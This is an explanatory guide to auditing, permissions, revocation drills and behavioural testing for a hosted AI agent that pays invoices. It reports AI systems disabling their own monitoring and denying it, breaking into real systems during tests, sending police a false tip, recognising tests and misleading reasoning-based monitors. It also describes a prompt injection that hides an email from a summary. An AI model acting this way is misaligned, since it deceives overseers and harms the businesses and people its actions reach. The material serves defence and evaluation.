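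Anthropic describes its session log as append-only, which means software can add entries but not change old ones. *Scaling Managed Agents* does not describe a hash chain or any other proof that a client could check. A client can partly make up for this by downloading each night's log, computing the file's SHA-256 fingerprint and storing the fingerprint where neither the provider nor the agent can change it. This exposes changes made after the download, but not before it.

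The agent should have no authority over the log, not even to pause it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring during their tasks and that one then denied it.

Protecting a log's integrity can conflict with privacy. OpenAI warns that keeping prompts and documents creates privacy obligations, and advises clients to keep mainly references and the details of each decision. If a chain is computed over the full text of the log, deleting a customer's address from an old entry breaks it. The system can avoid this by storing the document separately and putting only its fingerprint in the chain, which then stays intact if the document is deleted.

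### Comparing the log with the client's own records

The best way to find a payment missing from the log is to check another record. For the invoice agent, the client can match the provider's log against its own bank statement every day.

| Provider's log | Bank statement | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| $3,200 to V-104 | $3,200 to V-104's account | The log is right about this payment |
| No entry | $2,750 to an unknown account | The log is incomplete, or someone else used the account |
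| $900 to V-221 | No payment | The bank has rejected or not yet processed it, or the entry is false |
| $940 to V-221 | $490 to V-221's account | One of the systems made an error, or someone altered the log |

The client can't tell which of the two explanations for the $2,750 payment is right unless the agent has its own credential. If it does, the payment system's record will show whether the payment was made with the agent's credential or a person's login.

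The comparison works because the bank does not get its figures from the provider's log. The client should make sure that its other sources are also independent of the log. If the payment system copies the invoice number from the agent's tool call, its record will match the provider's log even when the agent paid under the wrong invoice. The bank statement does not show whether a payment was approved, so the client also has to check each payment against the accounting system.

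Other records can cover more than payments. OpenAI suggests combining three: the gateway's record of what the agent attempted and with what authority, the machine's record of the state of the agent's software, and the harness's record of the purpose and the credentials used. The client's mail server lists the messages the agent sent through it. The accounting system can list the files the agent opened, if read logging is on.

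These comparisons work only if the action leaves a trace in a system the client can see. If code in a provider-run sandbox copies the vendor list to a website, the bank and the mail server will have no record of it. The client then has only the provider's network log and nothing to compare it with.

### What the platforms export and keep

Levi's July 2026 comparison describes the records that the three main platforms make available.

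| Platform | What the client can see | How the client can export it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | The events of each session, including tool calls and each decision by a person to allow or deny one | Through the event stream |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Each agent's configuration, changes and runs | Through OpenAI's Compliance API, which lets Enterprise customers send records to security or legal-discovery software |
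| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Step-by-step traces, use of external tools, errors and connections between systems | In OpenTelemetry, a shared format, through Google Cloud's monitoring service |

Google's monitoring features were still in preview at the time. OpenAI's description is the least specific, because a record of a "run" could contain every input to every tool or little more than a start and end time. Before relying on any of the three, a client can ask for the exported log of one test payment and compare it with the entries listed above. If the payment tool is a custom tool, the client's own application handles the approval, so some entries will be missing from the export and the client has to log the approval itself.

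It is harder to compare how long the platforms keep their records. Levi reports that Anthropic keeps old versions of an agent's memory (the notes it carries from one session to the next) for 30 days by default, but this period does not cover the session log. Google's Code Execution sandbox keeps its working state for up to 14 days by default, so files that could help an investigator may be gone two weeks after a suspicious payment. A client should get the period for session records in writing and export them on its own schedule in any case. (A right to obtain the logs, and notice of incidents, are matters for the contract.)

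### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Article 12 does not require hash chains or any other specific protection against tampering.

Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the Act's term for an organization that uses the system. The client of a fully hosted agent would be the deployer but would control few of the logs, so its duty might cover little more than the logs it had exported.

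These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Pinsent Masons.

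Paying invoices is not on the Annex III list, so these rules very likely don't apply to the invoice agent. They probably would apply if a client used the same hosted agent to rank job applicants. The client might also take on the duties of a provider under Article 25, because it would have given a general-purpose system a high-risk use.

Six months is a fairly short time to keep a log. One of the break-ins by Claude models described earlier happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

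### The time between an act and its discovery

An event can be in the log for months before anyone reads it. Anthropic's October report includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the submission to 18 July. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip.

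Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police also had a record of it, but the notification had gone to a spam folder. Both organizations therefore held accurate records of the event for more than two months without knowing about it, and a hash chain would not have changed that.

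The test instructions also had a gap. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that they barred Claude from logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

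Anthropic judged that the cases in the report had minimal real-world impact, and this case came from a test rather than a client's agent in service. Monitoring of paying clients' agents may be better or worse. But the case shows that a company with the full log and strong reason to study it can still take ten weeks to notice something.

The earlier break-ins followed a similar pattern. Anthropic says the first of those it disclosed in July happened in April. It found the problem about three months later, when it began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, and it stopped all of its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.

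A search of the logs can also miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first review missed the January break-in because the AI agent used to find relevant transcripts overlooked some of them. Staff found those only while gathering material for METR. In the wider search that followed, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. That is too many for any team of people to read, so a client should expect software to do most of the reading and should ask how often it overlooks a known problem.

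Reviewing the invoice agent's log can stop a bad payment only if the review happens before the payment becomes final. If the agent makes 40 payments at one in the morning and an employee reads the log at nine, all 40 may already be final. The client could have the payment system hold each night's payments until noon, so that the nine o'clock review could stop a bad one, though vendors would receive their money a few hours later. A few events, such as a refused payment or a change to a vendor's bank account, should trigger an immediate alert, provided that the person who receives it at one in the morning can stop the agent.

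### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Ending a task may not cancel a token that another service has already received, and cancelling a credential does not stop work in progress.

Suppose an alert arrives at 01:20 and someone stops the invoice agent's session. If an attacker has copied the payment credential, it still works until it expires. The schedule will also start a new session the following night unless someone turns the schedule off. If the person revokes the payment credential instead, the agent can't make new payments with it, but it can keep emailing vendors to promise payment. Neither step recalls a payment that the bank has already accepted.

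In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 49% of organizations said they would contain an agent by disabling its identity or revoking its tokens, and 42% by shutting down the environment it runs in. These answers overlap, so the percentages don't show how many do both. Only 33% change the agent's access policies in real time, which would let a client block payments while the agent continues harmless work.

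The platforms differ in how quickly a revocation takes effect. Deleting a key from OpenAI's vault does not stop a session that is already running (see the section on sandboxing). According to Levi, Anthropic's service looks up credentials again at intervals during a session, so archiving a credential eventually affects running sessions without a restart. An agent can make quite a few payments in one interval, so the client should find out how long it is.

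OpenAI advises businesses to run response drills before they give an agent broad autonomy. For the invoice agent, the client could set up 20 payments of $1 each in a test account and order a stop after the third. The client should count how many more payments go through, then check whether the agent's credential still works from another program. It can then repeat the drill, revoking the credential first and watching what the agent does.

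## Sandboxes, permissions and logs compared

A client that has tested the sandbox, read the payment policy and rehearsed a stop still has to decide how much to rely on each result. The three controls support different claims, and a good result for one does little to make up for weak evidence about another.

| | Sandbox | Permissions | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim it supports | The agent's code cannot reach unlisted files or hosts | The agent cannot make a tool call that the policy forbids | The agent has not done X |
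| When it acts | During the work, as code tries to open a file or connection | Before each tool call takes effect | After the act |
| What it does not cover | Tool calls that run elsewhere, and what the code sends to an allowed host | The purpose of a call, and usually the calls before it | Acts that no system recorded, and whether anyone wanted the recorded ones |
| Who can check it | The client, with a connection test, though resistance to attack takes a specialist | The client, by reading the policy and sending requests it should refuse | The client, for acts that also leave a trace in its own systems |
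| How it usually fails | A setting leaves the network more open than anyone intended | The agent has more access than its task needs, or nobody switched enforcement on | Nobody reads it in time |
| Cost in usefulness | Someone must configure each new capability | The agent can't finish some legitimate tasks | Almost none for the agent, but staff must read the log and protect the data in it |

The row on failures is based on the incidents and surveys described earlier, not on a count. There are some measurements of how much permissions limit useful work. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) tests an authorization layer between agents and their tools on two benchmarks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded fell from 33% to zero. The share of ordinary tasks that agents completed also fell, by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points depending on the model and benchmark. If the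 worst of those figures carried over to an invoice agent that handles 40 payments a night, about three of them would go back to a person.

Permissions affect which of a model's requests succeed, but they don't change what the model tries to do. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) separated the two by recording each request from a model that had just read a malicious instruction, then submitting that same request under a broad credential and three kinds of narrow credential. Five small models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. The broad credential allowed 1,649 of them, and the narrow credentials allowed none.

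The other 405 requests failed even under the broad credential, so a client shouldn't assume that its permissions stopped every failed attack. It should also check the refused calls, because an agent that made no bad payments but had 50 attempts refused is in a very different state from one that never attempted any.

### Five cases for the invoice agent

Suppose the sandbox can contact only listed hosts, the gateway enforces the vendor list and the $5,000 limit, and someone compares the log with the bank statement each morning.

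| Case | Sandbox | Permissions | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in an invoice tells the agent to send the vendor list to an unknown address | Prevents an upload by the agent's code, misses an email | Prevent the email if the tool accepts only known recipients | Reveals it, after the data has gone |
| The agent tries to pay an unapproved vendor | Misses it | Prevent it | Reveals the attempt |
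| The agent pays for a $12,000 purchase in three parts | Misses it | A limit per payment misses it, a running total limits it | Reveals it if someone adds up the payments |
| The agent renews a subscription with an approved vendor | Misses it | Limit the loss to $5,000 | Reveals it to someone who knows which contracts the client wanted |
| The agent correctly carries out an instruction it has misunderstood | Misses it | Limit the loss | Reveals it only to someone who knows what the instruction meant |

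The sandbox gives significant protection only against the injected instruction, and even there that protection depends on how the data would leave. The sandbox blocks the upload but not an email, because the email tool runs outside it. A client that tests only the upload would therefore wrongly conclude that the data can't leave. The payment to an unapproved vendor is the easiest case, because the client can state the rule exactly and the gateway can apply it to every call.

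Split purchases are hard to control even with a running total. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, tested a policy engine that checks each request separately against a shared budget. The budget had room for 50 of 256 competing transfers, but about 80 went through because many of the checks used a balance that other payments were about to change. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, warns that repeated or fragmented payments can exceed the intended limit even when each one is valid. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem outside payments, where each step can look acceptable although nobody would have approved the sequence.

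Peng and Wu point out that approvals can go out of date in the same way. A manager might approve a $4,000 purchase that fits within the monthly budget, and another purchase might leave too little money for it before the payment goes out. Checking the budget again at the time of payment prevents the overspend, but it can cancel an approval that a person has already given. Peng and Wu's system can instead reserve the money while the manager decides. This feature is probably worth having for a client whose agent waits overnight for approvals.

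The vendor list and the limit do not stop the subscription renewal, but a rule requiring an approved invoice probably would.

Suppose the agent misunderstands an instruction. A manager writes "pay everything from V-104 for this month", meaning the invoices due this month, but the agent pays those dated this month, including an approved $3,200 bill that it pays three weeks early. The vendor, amount and approval are all correct, and the log matches the bank statement. Only the manager could notice the mistake, and only by comparing the original message with the list of payments. In months when both readings cover the same invoices, the payments would not reveal the misunderstanding at all. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the agent has understood its instructions.

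### Do layers multiply protection?

None of the three controls handles all five cases, so the usual advice is to combine them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends several independent controls, "each covering the failure modes of the others". Suppose, for illustration, that the sandbox, the permissions and the log review each miss 10% of harmful acts, and that their misses are independent. Together they would miss only 0.1% of harmful acts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

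Now suppose that a single shared misconfiguration disables all three for 2% of the time, or about a week a year. The share that gets through is 2%, plus 0.1% of the remaining 98%, which comes to about 2.1%. That is 21 times as much. Improving the controls one by one would hardly help. If each missed only 5%, the total would fall to about 2.0%, whereas halving the time lost to the misconfiguration would bring it down to about 1.1%. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

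*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example using AI safety methods. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes about AI models that build and test software, but the formula applies to any two controls:

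chance that both miss = (miss rate of one × miss rate of the other) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the two controls tend to miss the same cases and zero when their misses are unrelated. Ghanem turns this into a ratio that a client could measure. The client could write 200 harmful payment requests, run them through the gateway in a test account, and give the same 200 to the person who reviews the log. If the gateway misses 20 and the reviewer misses 30, we would expect both to miss about 3 of the same requests with unrelated misses. If both miss 12, the ratio is 12/3, or 4, and the second control adds much less protection than you would expect from its own score.

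The reviewer must not see the gateway's verdicts before forming a view. Ghanem notes that a person who reads a machine's verdict first is no longer independent of the machine, which is an argument against approval screens that open with "all policy checks passed". A test run on a day when the configuration is right will also miss a misconfiguration that occurs one week a year, so the client has to repeat at least a few of the requests regularly.

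The multiplication also assumes that all three controls apply to the act. The sandbox and the vendor rule never catch the $900 renewal. If the log review misses 10% of these renewals, 10% go unnoticed, and the agent has already paid for the other 90% by the time the review finds them.

### What the layers share

A client can check whether its own controls could fail together by asking who operates each one, which configuration file sets it up and which identity system protects it.

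If the provider manages the sandbox, the stored credentials and the session log, one faulty update could affect all three. The provider doesn't run the bank or the client's accounting system, so a bank statement adds more evidence than another report from the provider would.

All three controls can fail together if they share a configuration file, a risk that is easy to overlook. If a developer starts the invoice agent with the settings meant for testing, that one mistake could open the network, leave the gateway recording refusals without enforcing them, and send the log to a folder that nobody reads. If the controls share an identity system, an intruder who takes over an administrator's login may be able to add a host to the network list, change the payment policy and delete the exported logs. A client can reduce this risk by giving the three powers to different people and keeping the exported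 logs in an account that none of them can alter.

Controls can also depend on the same data. If the gateway, the payment system and the morning review all use the same vendor list, a fraudster who gets onto that list passes all three checks.

Different suppliers don't guarantee independence either. Ghanem describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem also cites research that found that AI models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If a client uses a model to check whether the agent's payments fit the mandate, and the agent runs on the same or a similar model, both may mistake the same renewal notice for a bill.

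Suresh and Gao's system deliberately uses the same code to make each decision and write its log entry, so that the entry can't differ from the decision. But a call that bypasses the gateway also bypasses the log, so the client would still need an outside record to find it.

The four break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests had a shared cause. Anthropic reported in September that all of them happened in environments built by the same partner. It says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, but they were off during these tests. Anthropic turns them off to measure what a model can do, and says this is safe only if the test is properly contained. The tests therefore ran without safeguards because people trusted the containment. A client takes a similar risk if it turns off approval prompts because it has a gateway.

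One control that did work was run by a third party. A model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and the library's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

### What organizations do when an agent oversteps

Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked 418 IT and security professionals what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. Thirty-eight percent said the action requires human approval, 24% said it must be logged, and 11% said they block it automatically. Token Security commissioned the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The company sells identity-based security for AI agents, so a low figure for automatic blocking serves its commercial interests.

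The figure is still hard to dismiss. If "scope" means a technical permission, the agent shouldn't be able to exceed it, and blocking ought to be the normal answer. If it means the mandate, few organizations could block automatically, because few can write the mandate down as rules. Respondents probably differed in which meaning they had in mind, but the results don't show who meant which.

Human approval is the most common answer, and its value depends on how carefully people review each request. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were likely for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate for dangerous ones may be lower. A client that relies on approvals should plant a few bad requests and count how many its managers refuse. Nearly a quarter answered logging, which is reasonable only when the client can still undo an action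 after someone reads about it in the log.

### Which control to demand first

When the client can easily undo the agent's work, it should first ask for the log and a tested way to reverse mistakes. An agent that sorts invoices into folders or drafts replies to vendors can make some errors without much harm if someone finds them. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, also matches controls to what an agent does. According to the site, an agent that only observes needs limited data access, authentication, logging and basic testing, while one that acts alone also needs enforced limits, a way to roll back its work and a named human owner.

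For irreversible work, permissions come first. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) advises using fixed rules, such as transaction limits, for any requirement that can be expressed outside the model, and human approval for irreversible operations. The invoice agent does irreversible work, so its client should start with the payment system's own limits on vendor, amount and total. The client can also make some irreversible work reversible by delaying it until someone has read the log, as with the payments held until noon.

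For confidential work, the client should first check the sandbox's network limits and the list of records the agent can read. A log offers little protection here, because nobody can take back a customer file once a stranger has it. OpenAI points out that even if the agent needs approval to send a message, it may already have read sensitive data, and that data could still leave by another permitted route. The client therefore has to check both the sandbox and every tool that can send data out, including email and web search.

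### The case against tight limits

Ordinary payment software can already pay listed vendors up to a fixed amount. Businesses use agents to handle situations nobody wrote a rule for. A client that forbids everything it hasn't anticipated may end up paying more for an agent that does only what its existing software could do.

Some evidence supports this objection. Suresh and Gao compared their system, AGENTCAP, with Progent, which has a model write a policy for each task. Progent's policies often allowed only the values that the model had anticipated, and agents completed 68% of ordinary tasks under Progent, compared with 78% under AGENTCAP. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who let a classifier review their coding agent's actions instead of approving each one themselves produce about 25% more code changes. That is the company's own figure, and the people who switched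 may already have been more productive.

Tight limits can also reduce safety. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult may push staff towards tools with less oversight. Dung and Mai call the burden of making a system safe a "safety tax", and argue that the higher it is, the more tempting it becomes to avoid it. If the invoice agent refuses too many real bills, someone in finance may start pasting invoices into a personal chatbot account, where none of the client's controls apply.

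The objection is weaker for the invoice agent than for many others. Most of the agent's value comes from reading untidy scans, matching invoices to orders and working out why an amount is wrong, and a vendor list and a payment limit don't restrict any of that. A refusal also doesn't have to end the work. In Hagverdiyev's tests, the models went on to a safe next step after 54% to 100% of refusals, depending on the model, although the tests didn't check whether they finished the task correctly.

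An agent that looks for new suppliers can't do its job if it is restricted to a list of approved vendors. The client could let that agent search freely, compare prices and draft an order, but let only a person place it.

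## Behavioural testing: how likely the agent is to overstep

An agent that searches freely for suppliers has permissions much wider than its mandate. The invoice agent has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its gateway can't distinguish a $900 bill from a $900 renewal. Whether it stays within its mandate depends on what the model does when a renewal notice arrives. The most direct way to find out is to run the agent on many such cases and count how often it oversteps.

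### What a clean record proves

If the provider runs the invoice agent on 5,000 test invoices and it never oversteps, the agent's violation rate may still be above zero, because a rare fault could easily fail to appear in that many invoices.

If the agent oversteps on a fraction *p* of invoices, it handles any one invoice correctly with probability 1 − *p*. It handles *n* independent invoices correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually ask which *p* would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

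(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent never oversteps in *n* trials, the rule of three gives 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on its true rate of overstepping. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of that length would find no overstepping.

For 5,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. A client whose agent handles 20,000 invoices a month could then see up to 12 violations a month on average. The true figure may be far lower, but the test can't show that. If the agent had overstepped once in those trials, the bound would rise to about 0.095%, or 19 violations a month.

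That client might want to limit violations to one a year. It handles 240,000 invoices a year, so it needs 3/*n* to equal 1/240,000, which takes 720,000 clean trials, or three years' worth of its invoices. A client with 40 payments a night needs about 44,000 clean trials for the same limit, which is still more than most providers are likely to run for one customer.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

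The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the provider made its 5,000 invoices by running 50 templates 100 times each, and the agent tends to handle a template the same way every time, the test is closer to 50 independent trials than to 5,000, and the bound is about 6%. Running one case several times is still useful, because a model can respond differently to identical input and a single good run may be luck. In one of the break-ins from misconfigured test environments, a Claude model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, and in most of the reruns it continued the attack.

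The trials also have to resemble real use. Suppose one in 1,000 of the large client's invoices is actually a renewal notice, and the test set contains none. The agent could then mishandle every renewal, about 20 a month, even though the test supposedly limited violations to 12. Testing 300 different renewal notices would fix this, but adding more ordinary invoices wouldn't. If the agent handled all 300 without a violation, that would limit its violation rate for renewals to 1%, or about one bad renewal every five months. This approach works well for situations that somebody has thought of.

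Even a well-chosen case may not produce normal behaviour if the model can tell that it is in a test. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones. Simulations run for certification have the same weakness. A test can therefore overstate or understate how likely the agent is to overstep. When Anthropic rebuilt part of the Claude Mythos 5 break-in as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network. For the invoice agent, an easy precaution is to build the test from last year's real invoices instead of using obviously made-up vendors.

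Finally, the test needs a judge, human or automated, to recognize violations. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to 24 a month. A judge that reads the agent's explanations is particularly easy to mislead. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A judge for the invoice agent should compare the payments with the approvals and ignore what the agent wrote about them.

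The rule of three does not hold against an attacker who adapts, because it assumes that the agent has a fixed violation rate and that the cases it sees are a random sample. A fraudster tries different wordings on an invoice until one works, then sends that one again, so the violation rate the client experiences depends on how hard someone is trying to cause violations.

### Tests with people trying to break the agent

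Red teaming means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, is an early demonstration of why this matters for agents. It describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the simulated workplaces of AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to write new attacks for that particular model. When they tried these attacks on tasks they had held back, the success rate rose to 81%.

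That model had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor, so a client that saw only those results would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The model is long obsolete, but the lesson about method still applies. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the agent-attack platform Gray Swan Arena, warns that good scores against fixed attacks give "a false sense of security". The speaker's team runs competitions on that platform and so has an interest in saying this, but CAISI's results support the warning.

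CAISI also measured how much repeating an attack raises its success rate. Across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would be practically certain to succeed. The 80% average suggests that some attacks almost never worked on some tasks, however often CAISI repeated them, which is another reason not to count repeated runs as independent trials.

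Public competitions have since produced much larger samples. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on 22 models would keep to their deployment policies under attack. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them caused a violation.

A later competition, held with help from CAISI, its British counterpart and several model makers, is closer to the invoice agent's situation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page, that the agent would read during an ordinary task. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing message tells the agent to mark an email about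 a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer with no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the answer. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

The results look very different per attempt and after many attempts.

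| Test | Success on a single attempt | Result after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57%, averaged over five tasks | 80% after 25 tries of each attack |
| Competition, Claude Opus 4.5 (most robust) | 0.5% | At least one success in 13 of 37 scenarios, over about 12,000 attempts |
| Competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro (least robust) | 8.5% | At least one success in all 37 scenarios, over about 19,600 attempts |

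(CAISI repeated the same attacks, while the competitors kept inventing new ones, so the rows don't measure quite the same thing.)

A provider could truthfully advertise that its agent resists 99.5% of attacks, even though a patient fraudster would have found a way through in a third of the scenarios. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers were not running out of ideas. When the researchers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% is therefore the success rate while attackers are still searching for an attack that works. Once they have found a good one, its chance of succeeding each time they use it is closer to one in two.

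Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on an agent's single-turn vulnerability, because the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real fraudster usually knows less. This is a reasonable point, but the rates average over beginners as well as experts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants could also try an attack without submitting it for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. Nearly 13% of the submitted attempts succeeded. A fraudster could also gain as much as the entire $40,000 prize pool from eight payments by the invoice agent.

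All 13 models are now at least a generation old, and most ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, so a client shouldn't assume these rates apply to the agent it is about to buy. Newer models may well do better. In a set of attacks saved from the competition, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Makers often publish prompt-injection results in the system card released with a new model. A client should check whether each percentage is per attempt or after many attempts, and whether the attackers could adapt. It should also look for results on tool use, since attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that call business tools, as the invoice agent does, and 2.5% of attempts against coding agents.

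### What the model maker's own evidence adds

Besides attacks, CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists the risk that a model nobody has tampered with may still pursue the wrong objective. Model makers study this under the name of alignment, which roughly means whether a model does what its makers and users intend. They have access to the model's training and internal workings, which no client has, so it would help clients to be able to rely on their conclusions.

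The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and it lists as a limitation that Anthropic's models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company raised its estimate of one kind of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of its models' recent break-ins.

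The non-profit evaluator METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because they had confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, which makes the criticism more credible.

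For a client, METR's reason matters more than its verdict. A model too limited to cause a catastrophe undetected may still be able to renew a $900 subscription, which takes no unusual skill. An argument from limited capability also gets weaker with each new model. And the report is about catastrophic harm, so even a flawless version would provide little evidence about unwanted renewals.

Anthropic's experience with the break-ins is a further reason for caution. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. Anthropic says that building evaluations that reflect a model's behaviour in real use is an open research problem. Its investigation also found that Claude Opus 4.7, which had assumed it was allowed to attack a real company,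 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized. Stating the limits of the invoice agent's authority in its instructions does not replace a control, but it probably lowers the violation rate and takes little effort.

An agent that behaves well in its maker's tests may not do so in a client's accounts department. Alignment training "often generalizes poorly", according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December by the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so evaluators may learn less by reading what a model writes.

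Still, there is good evidence that training reduces violations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced all ten. The improvement also held on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic also found, on a test it had held back from training, that adding alignment exercises reduced the kind of biased reasoning seen in the break-ins. In the competition, a model's resistance to attack depended more on which company had trained it, and how, than on its general ability.

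These results can be reconciled with Lindsey's remark. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and training works best when somebody can measure the behaviour it is meant to reduce. Nobody has a benchmark for an individual client's mandate. The maker's evidence is therefore a good reason to prefer one model over another, but it doesn't replace testing the agent that the client will use.

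### What to ask the provider for

Such tests have no settled format yet. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public how the effectiveness of security controls varies with the model, the surrounding software and the tools. It also asked which documents from model developers would help the companies that build on their models. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that security concerns are holding back agent adoption. Commenters also wanted the government to offer guidance and promote standards.

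In the meantime, a client can ask for tests on its own configuration, meaning the same model, instructions, tools and limits that its agent will have in service. It should also ask for raw counts, because "99.9% safe" could mean one violation in 1,000 trials or 100 in 100,000, and the first leaves much more uncertainty about the true rate. A useful report might look like this example, which uses made-up numbers.

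| Kind of case | Different cases | Violations | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approved invoices | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Renewal notices from listed vendors | 300 | 2 | 2.1% |
| Late fees and other small additions | 300 | 0 | 1% |
| Hidden instructions, from testers who adapted to the agent | 200 | 1 | None, because an attacker chooses the case |

A single total of three violations in 3,800 cases would look excellent but hide the second row, where two violations occurred in only 300 renewals. The client has to decide before the test what counts as a violation. For late fees, this means settling a question about its mandate that it may have been avoiding. The count should include payments that the agent attempted but the gateway refused, because the purpose of the test is to learn what the agent tries to do.

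The report also needs a date and an exact model version. Strictly speaking, a new model resets *n* to zero, because the old trials measured a different agent. Smaller changes can matter too. Of the saved attacks from the competition, 30% succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning on and 35% with it off. A newer model isn't always safer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of the behaviours behind the break-ins, though its successor did better.

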